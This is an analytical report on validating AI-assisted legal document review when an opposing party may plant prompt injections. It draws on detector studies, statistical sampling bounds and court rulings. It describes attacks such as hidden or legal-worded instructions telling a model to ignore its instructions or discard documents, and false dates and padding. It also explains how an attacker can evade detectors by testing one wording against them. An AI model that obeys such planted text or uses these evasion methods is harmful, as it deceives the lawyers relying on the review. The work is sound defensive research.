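A false-alarm rate of about 1% would flag roughly 5,000 documents. Many detectors do far worse on legal text. In November 2026, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* reported tests of eleven freely available detectors, all small classifiers, on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. The three researchers work at Ivo AI, a contract-review company.

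One detector flagged 92% of the private contracts, although the researchers had altered none of them. Two detectors flagged every public contract. At those rates, a team would have to read nearly the whole discard pile. Another detector flagged no clean contracts, but it could barely distinguish doctored contracts from clean ones.

The researchers compared the detectors with a simple rule that searches for five patterns of stock phrases telling a model to ignore or forget its earlier instructions. The rule flagged 0.29% of the private contracts and none of the public ones. It caught two of the nine planted instructions (22%). None of the eleven detectors beat it on both false alarms and detection. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean contracts, the best detector caught 32% of the doctored public contracts and 38% of the private ones.

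The researchers inserted each of nine instructions into 60 contracts from each collection, then checked whether the detector scored the doctored version higher than the original. They needed to compare the two versions because some detectors' scores depended almost entirely on the contract. For one detector, the choice of contract explained 98% of the variation in scores on the private collection, and the choice of inserted text explained essentially none.

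The best of the eleven detectors ranked the doctored version higher roughly 89% of the time. Much of that was sensitivity to editing, because it also ranked versions with harmless inserts higher 73% of the time in the public collection and 83% in the private one.

Prompted language models did much better. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 about an instruction's target and its effect. Opus ranked every doctored contract above its original. Haiku did so for almost all of them, but it also flagged more than 80% of contracts with a harmless request to AI readers, such as to mention the agreement's date. Running Haiku first and having Opus check only the contracts it flagged removed those false alarms. On the private contracts, this combination caught 90% of the attacks and flagged no clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

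That zero probably comes from a test of the language models on only the 60 host contracts. Haiku's false-alarm rates, 1.67% and 5.00%, match one and three contracts out of 60 but no whole number out of 683 or 510. Zero false alarms in 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 4.9%, which would mean about 22,000 flags in the running example. A team can measure the detector's false-alarm rate with little effort by running it on the team's own ordinary email before the case starts.

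An opponent can also create false alarms on purpose. If it added a harmless note for AI readers to every email footer, a detector like Haiku could flag most of the collection, and the few emails with hostile notes would be lost among the rest.

### Why the detection rates do not carry over

The 90% applies to nine wordings. Each appeared in 60 contracts, making 540 doctored documents per collection, but these are not independent pieces of evidence about what an opponent might write. If a detector caught all 540 and we wrongly treated them as independent, we would conclude that it catches at least 99.4% of attacks. Treating the nine wordings as the independent observations lowers that bound to 72%. Even the 72% bound assumes the opponent picks its wording at random from the same source as the researchers, when it will actually look for one that works.

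The detectors' weaknesses were easy to find. One detector flagged 61% of short test sentences that told the reader to omit something from its output, but none of the sentences in another of the five categories of harmful instruction. Another flagged three of the four most blatant instructions on their own, but only 2% of the contracts containing them, because the surrounding text diluted the signal. Seven of the eleven detectors gave an instruction a lower score when it named an AI system as its reader, although naming one should be a warning sign.

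Changing the review question from service levels to confidentiality also reordered the ranking. One detector went from ranking the doctored contract higher less than half the time to doing so about 77% of the time.

None of the eleven could detect visible claims that a question was already settled, such as a claim that counsel had approved the relevant terms. The language models caught some, and the cheaper model caught more than the expensive one. The researchers did not test hidden text or plain false statements.

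Detector performance also varied between datasets in other tests. In Liu (2026), *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector that scored highest on one benchmark caught 95% of the attacks there but only 2% of the attacks in another, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Its training data had included complete inputs from the first benchmark. Liu treats all the detection rates as upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real opponent would adapt. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that a simple word-frequency detector raised more false alarms on legal text, while a different detector no longer detected attacks in computer code.

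General-purpose detectors did even worse on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found seven of these and another found five. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés. Most of the hidden text was ordinary lists of skills, which look normal once software has extracted them from the page.

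### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Such a list is detectable because it is hidden from human readers. Software can check every document for hidden text, so it could find a single planted email among 450,000, which a sample of 1,500 would almost certainly miss.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden prompt injections in PDFs and web pages. It splits a document into blocks of text and compares each block with a short list of typical injection phrases. When a block resembles one, the tool makes an image of that part of the page and reads the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR). It treats suspicious words as hidden if they are in the extracted text but not in the image. The method does not depend on how someone hid the words, and in tests it caught white text, tiny text, text outside the page and altered fonts.

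The tool raised three false alarms on 3,257 machine-learning conference papers, or 0.092%. At that rate it would raise about 400 false alarms on the discard pile, few enough for people to read. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one. But this test was partly circular, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list.

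Each paper took 68 seconds to process on a laptop. At that speed, 450,000 documents would take nearly a year on one laptop, or about four days on a hundred, though most emails are much shorter than a conference paper.

Because the tool starts from a list of phrases, it skips hidden text that does not resemble an instruction, such as those lists of skills. An opponent could hide a false date the same way. The team can close this gap by comparing all the text in every document, as Zhang and colleagues did with two detectors. Their main detector, which produced the 1% figure, took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, which would come to about $45 for the discard pile. The other gives a vision-language model the page images and the extracted text, and would cost about $6,000 for the same pile. Its flags were correct more often (93% against 86%), but it sometimes reported that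 plainly visible text was hidden.

About a quarter of the résumés in one dataset did not get a valid result from both detectors, mainly because the more expensive detector timed out on long files. An opponent could exploit this by planting content in long attachments. The team should therefore list every file that a check failed to process and have people read those files, or at least sample them separately.

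### Rerunning the model on cleaned text

The team can also remove all invisible content from a document and check whether the model's decision changes. Bicakci proposes a cleaning step for grant applications that keeps only the text a person can read, logs anything suspicious, and stores digital fingerprints of the original and cleaned versions. He reports no tests of how well the step works and acknowledges that it cannot cover every hiding place.

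For document review, the team would run the same model and prompt on both versions of every discard. A change from "not relevant" to "relevant" suggests that something invisible affected the original decision. Some decisions will change anyway, so the team would also need to run the originals again for comparison, as in the paired test.

It is safer to move a document into the marked set if the model calls either the original or the cleaned version relevant, because cleaning can delete real evidence, such as a damaging remark in a hidden comment. The elusion sample must then come from the documents left in the discard pile after both runs.

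Each check leaves some kinds of planted content untouched:

| Planted content in a relevant document | Detector that reads the text | Page compared with extracted text | Rerun on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | May catch it, depending on the wording | Usually catches it | Catches it if cleaning removes it and the decision changes |
| Hidden false statement | Usually misses it | Catches it only if the tool compares all the text | Catches it if cleaning removes it and the decision changes |
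| Visible instruction in legal wording | Small classifiers mostly miss it, language models often catch it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Visible false statement | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Visible padding | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last two rows are the most worrying because a visible false date can also deceive the assessors. Good census checks would lead a careful opponent to use that kind of content.

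### Planting documents to test the review

The reviewing party can run a seeded test by planting attacks of its own. The team copies documents it already knows are relevant, adds planted content to the copies, and runs them through the same software, model and prompt as everything else. It then counts how many copies the model discards and how many the detectors flag. The contract experiment, which included originals and harmless inserts, is a good template. The team has to keep a list of the copies and remove them before the elusion test, because any left in would inflate the count of missed documents.

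If the model discards 40 of 300 seeded copies but keeps the originals, the team knows that the attack works and can change the model, the prompt or the text extraction before the real review. If the model keeps all 300, the 95% upper confidence limit on the discard rate is about 1%. That limit applies only to content like what the team planted, and a vendor's own test has the same weakness.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn this kind of test into a "stress-test certificate". The team first declares a procedure for altering documents, such as adding each of ten routing notes or simulating bad scans. It then applies the procedure to a random sample of relevant documents and counts those for which the review discards at least one altered version. Each sampled document either has a discarded version or doesn't, so the usual exact bound applies. If the review discards no versions in a sample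 of 300 documents, then with a 2.5% error allowance, the upper limit on the share of relevant documents that would have a discarded version is 1.22%.

They also bound the average share of versions that the review discards, which can be far lower than the share of documents that at least one note can make it discard. If ten notes each make the model discard 2% of documents, the average is 2%. But if the notes work independently of one another, at least one of them works on about 18% of documents. The higher figure applies when an opponent can test every note on each document and plant the one that works best.

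The sampled documents must represent all the relevant documents, including those the model missed. A sample of 300 from the documents the model marked would not be valid, because those are the easiest for the model to recognise. At 8% prevalence, the team would have to label about 3,750 random documents to find 300 relevant ones, more than twice the work of the elusion test.

The certificate covers only the declared alterations. It would be good evidence that the review tolerates bad scans or ten known routing notes, but it doesn't limit how many errors an eleventh note could cause.

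### One wording that gets through every time

Suppose a detector catches 31% of planted documents, about as many as the best small classifier caught in the public contracts. If it had an independent 31% chance of catching each of the 21 emails, it would have about a 0.04% chance (0.69^21) of missing them all. One flagged email could then lead the team to the other 20, so even a mediocre detector would be a strong defence.

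But if the detector's result depends only on the wording, and the opponent uses the same wording in every email, the detector will catch either all 21 emails or none. It misses all of them 69% of the time if the wording is picked at random, and nearly every time if the opponent has tested the wording first. Testing is easy because anyone can download the eleven detectors in the contract study.

The real detectors were somewhere in between. For five of the eleven, the choice of inserted text explained between 42% and 86% of the variation in scores on the public contracts. A 90% detection rate can hide the same problem. A detector that always caught eight of nine wordings but caught the ninth only 10% of the time would average 90%, yet an opponent who used only the ninth would evade it 90% of the time.

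A random sample has no such blind spot, because rewording an email does not change its chance of selection.

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches what the first one missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari write the share that escapes a series of detectors as:

(1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × (1 − γ₃) × …

Here γ₁ is the share of planted documents that the first detector catches, and each later γ is the share that the next detector catches of those all the earlier ones missed. If two detectors each catch 80% of planted documents and their misses are independent, 4% escape both. If the second detector catches only a quarter of what the first missed, 15% escape both, even though the second detector catches 80% when tested alone.

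It is also hard to measure the share of missed documents that each later detector catches. If a team plants 100 test documents and the first detector catches 80, only 20 remain to test the second. If the second catches 16 of those, the team can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 60% of what the first misses, and only for the wordings the team planted.

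## What would an adapted validation protocol look like, and what could it certify?

An adapted protocol needs detectors to find particular planted documents, because a random sample will probably miss any given one. It also needs the random sample to provide a guarantee, because detectors provide none about the documents they miss. The two must be used in an order that keeps one from compromising the other. Grossman and Cormack noted in January 2021 that no organisation certified review tools or validation protocols, so "certify" here means to make a statement that a statistician would defend.

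### One run of the protocol

The run below uses the running example. Lawyers will read the 50,000 marked documents anyway, so that reading does not count as validation.

1. **Record the files.** The team fingerprints every file on arrival, assigns its own numbers, and demands working copies of anything the software can't open. (No labels.)
2. **Remove exact duplicates.** Suppose 500,000 distinct documents remain. (No labels.)
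3. **Write and test the prompt.** The model reads each document in a separate request, and the team tests the prompt on about 1,000 random documents first. Ahmadia and colleagues say that whoever writes the prompt should not see a control set's contents. (1,000 labels, which cannot count towards the final bound.)
4. **Run the census checks.** Software compares every page with its extracted text. Suppose it flags 400 discards, about as many as PhantomLint's false-alarm rate would produce, and people find nothing relevant in them. (400 labels.)
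5. **Freeze the decisions.** The team saves the list of 50,000 marked and 450,000 discarded documents, along with the prompt and the model version. (No labels.)
6. **Draw the samples.** A short script picks 1,500 discards and 400 marked documents, using a random seed that the opponent can't know. (No labels.)
7. **Label blind.** The team shuffles in 100 documents that the lead lawyer has already confirmed as relevant, to measure how many the assessors recognise. (2,000 labels.)
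8. **Calculate the bound.** The assessors find nothing relevant among the 1,500 discards, so the limit is 896 missed documents at 95% confidence. (No labels.)
9. **Follow the failure plan if necessary.** The team wrote this plan before drawing the samples. (No labels unless something failed.)

The total is 3,400 labels, or 0.7% of the collection, and fewer than half of them contribute to the bound.

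The 400 marked documents keep the assessors from expecting every document to be irrelevant. They also provide a check on the lawyers, which fits Cameron's argument that validation has to cover people and machine together. Suppose the assessors call 320 of the 400 relevant, and the lawyers reject 16 of those 320 in their ordinary review of the marked set. If the assessors are right, the lawyers have wrongly rejected about 2,000 relevant documents across the whole marked set, more than twice the limit for the discard pile.

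Ahmadia and colleagues prefer a single random sample of the whole collection as the final test, which is simpler and also covers the lawyers' mistakes. But only about 1,350 of 1,500 documents drawn this way would be discards, so the upper limit on wrongly discarded documents would rise to about 1,000.

Another of their recommendations needs changing when an opponent supplied the documents. Their assessors label blind, then look again at every document where they disagreed with the original decision, and may change their label. If planted content caused the original decision, this second look could lead an assessor to abandon a correct label. The team can allow the second look, but should count a document as relevant if the assessor called it relevant either time.

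### Deciding in advance what a failure triggers

For an ordinary review that fails validation, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest revising the prompt, lowering the cut-off score, or reading more of the categories where the errors are concentrated, and then validating again. They also say it may be prudent not to commit to specific numerical results beforehand, because the parties may need to renegotiate. That flexibility makes sense when two sides are bargaining over a production. A team testing in private has nobody to hold it to its standard, so it should write down its response before anyone labels a document. A reasonable plan might be:

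- If a sampled discard is relevant but shows no sign of planted content, the team reports the higher limit. For one such document, that is 1,421.
- If a sampled discard contains planted content, the team searches the whole collection for the same trick, fixes the prompt or the text extraction, reruns the review and draws a new sample.
- If the assessors recognise fewer than 70 of the 100 known documents, the team retrains them and draws a new sample. It checks this before anyone counts the discard labels, so that the decision can't depend on them.

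The run above uses the whole 5% error allowance on one sample of discards. A team that wants the option of a second test after a rerun could allow 2.5% for each test, but the limit given by a clean first sample would then rise to about 1,105.

### What the team could put in writing

After a clean sample, the team could sign this:

> We fingerprinted the supplied files on arrival and fixed the model's decisions before sampling. We then drew 1,500 documents at random from the 450,000 that the model had marked not relevant, using a seed that the supplying party could not know. Our assessors did not know the model's decisions, and found none of the 1,500 relevant. We are 95% confident that if they read all 450,000, they would label at most 896 relevant. This limit includes relevant documents that planted content caused the model to discard, but not documents we never received or documents that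 would also mislead our assessors. We drew no other sample of the discards for this test.

The limit covers only documents the assessors would recognise. If they recognised 80 of the 100 known documents, allowing for ordinary oversights would raise the limit to about 1,560, as calculated earlier.

Two stronger statements are tempting, but the result supports neither of them.

The 0.2% is a share of all the discards, not of the documents with planted content, so it does not support the claim that "planted content fools our model less than 0.2% of the time." If the opponent planted instructions in 21 emails and all 21 worked, the sample would still be clean 93% of the time.

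If the lawyers confirm 40,000 relevant documents, recall is at least 97.8%. This doesn't certify that the review found 97.8% of the evidence that matters, because recall counts every relevant document equally. The review could have missed up to 896 relevant documents, and everything that matters could be among them.

### What more labels would buy

The table compares three budgets for sampling the discards. The hours assume that an assessor labels 50 documents an hour.

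| Discards labelled | Hours | Limit on missed documents if the sample is clean | Limit if one sampled document is relevant | Chance of drawing any of 21 suppressed emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30 | 896 | 1,421 | 6.8% |
| 15,000 | 300 | 88 | 140 | 51% |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 20 | 33 | 95% |

The smallest budget is enough for a party worried about ordinary error. The largest is barely enough to rule out 21 missed emails, and it takes about as long as the entire 1,123-hour human review in the Redgrave study. This also assumes that assessors recognise every relevant document. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of catching at least one of the 21 emails falls from 95% to 87%.

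A team with 15,000 labels might do better to read all 9,000 discards from the central witnesses in the key months, then sample 6,000 of the other 441,000. The overall limit after a clean result would be 218 instead of 88, but the assessors would see every email in the group most likely to matter. If the opponent had hidden all 21 emails outside that group, the sample would have a 25% chance of including at least one. This approach seems worthwhile when the case depends on what a few people knew, provided the opponent didn't control the facts that define the group.

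### Is generative AI review just a new kind of TAR?

Most of this protocol's steps come from the validation of technology-assisted review (TAR), and specialists disagree about whether those methods are good enough to validate review by language models.

Ahmadia and colleagues describe generative AI review as technology-assisted review "with a new classification engine". They argue that a team can sample the results and measure the errors in the same way, whatever sorted the documents. They accept that a model's answers vary slightly between runs, but say that models set to choose their most likely response are more consistent than human review teams.

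The Redgrave study is good evidence for this view. According to Keeling, the AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents using 18 hours of lawyers' time, while a 24-person team working with a trained classifier found 64%. The tool's precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39%. The recall figures rest on only 73 relevant documents, so the tool's true recall could plausibly be between 78% and 94%. Cimplifi, a vendor that supported the study, treats the result as validating generative AI review in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

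The National Law Review reports that some have suggested language models remove the need for TAR's protocols and validation statistics. Dropping them would be a particularly bad idea with an opponent's documents, because a team that never samples its discards cannot put a useful upper limit on how much it missed.

Neil Cameron's *From TAR TO HAR Report*, which Legal IT Insider published in March 2026, takes the opposing view that relying on the existing TAR framework alone is likely to lead to a major discovery failure and a judicial sanction. ("HAR" stands for human AI-assisted review.)

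Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, raised several concerns about this kind of validation after watching a mock hearing at the Legalweek conference, where the judge approved generative AI review because of its validation statistics. Recall and precision measure whether a review retrieved the right documents, but lawyers also use these tools to summarise evidence and decide which witnesses look important. The same prompt can produce materially different results an hour later. And the TREC Legal Track independently tested earlier search methods, but nobody had organised a similar benchmark for generative AI.

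The two sides disagree less than they seem to. After the Redgrave study, Cameron wrote that solid evidence now supported yes-or-no classification and that statistical validation carries over to it. His remaining objection is to summaries, chronologies and other interpretive work, which have no set of correct answers to check against.

Ahmadia and colleagues are right about the elusion test for yes-or-no decisions on an opponent's documents. The test works even if the model's answers vary, as long as the team freezes the decisions before testing them.

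Their advice on early testing is less reassuring here. They say a team can apply a validated prompt to the full collection and be confident that it will perform consistently, although they still recommend a final test in most cases. In the running example, the early sample of 1,000 would contain about 80 relevant documents but have only a 4% chance of including any of the 21 emails. The team could use that sample to show that the prompt works on average, but the opponent isn't attacking its average performance.

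The benchmark that Cameron wants would help a team choose a tool, but it would not settle this either, because the opponent can pick its documents after the results are out. Cameron's point about interpretation is stronger when an opponent supplied the documents, because the opponent could steer the summaries. A team that relies on summaries therefore needs a separate sample of them. Ahmadia and colleagues themselves warn that a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its decision, and may make reviewers rely on the model too much.

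### Who can demand to see the results

A party that uses AI to choose which of its own documents to hand over owes its opponent some account of the process, though often not the numbers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* asked the judge to stop LinkedIn from filtering documents with search terms before the AI review, to make it run the tool on all the files it had collected, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers. The judge refused all three requests.

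WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that courts dislike "discovery on discovery", or demands to investigate how the other side searched, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case had pointed only to the size of the review population, 204,444 documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order in that case does not bind other courts, and that the plaintiffs never challenged letting the AI make the final decisions. LinkedIn's lawyers must still certify under Rule 26(g) that they made a reasonable inquiry. When no person reads most of the documents, that inquiry consists largely of designing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records.

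Parties can agree to share more. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed in advance to disclose their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. ACEDS concludes that anyone who wants these figures should negotiate for them at the start of the case. A party worried about planted content could use the same negotiation to ask for files in their original format and a list of any that contain hidden text.

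A party reviewing what its opponent sent has no production to certify, so it can usually keep its prompt, its sample and any failures to itself.

That privacy may end when an expert witness relies on the review. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that the AI prompts an expert's team used to pick documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. A team whose results may reach an expert should save every prompt and document list from the start.

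The team will also have to reveal some of its work if it wants a court to act on planted content. An email with a hidden instruction, plus a fingerprint showing that the instruction was in the file when it arrived, would be much more specific evidence than the document count that failed in *Schulte*.

### An experiment on the whole protocol

The injection experiments described earlier measured how models responded to planted text. None had people label a blind random sample of the discards, so they do not show how well the whole protocol would work.

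The mathematics already establishes how often the bound would be wrong if the labels were correct. An experiment would need to measure how many suppressed documents the assessors recognise, and how many the census checks catch when the attacker knows about the checks.

The 45,004 documents that the Redgrave study took from a public opioid archive would be a good starting set for testing the protocol. About 3,300 of them would be relevant at the rate the expert found. An attacking team would choose some of the relevant documents and try to suppress them with hidden instructions, visible instructions in legal wording, false statements or padding. It could practise on the same model and would know everything about the protocol except the random seed. A second team would run the protocol without knowing which documents, if any, the attackers had altered. The researchers would also run the review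 on the original documents and on copies with harmless edits, to separate the effect of the attacks from ordinary variation.

An elusion sample would contain too few suppressed documents to measure how well people recognise them. The assessors should therefore also label at least 100 successfully suppressed documents of each kind, shuffled among ordinary ones. That would be enough to estimate the share they recognise to within about ten percentage points.

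The clean-sample limit would depend heavily on those shares. If assessors recognised only 5% of the emails with false dates, for example, the limit would rise from 896 to about 17,900 for attacks of that kind.
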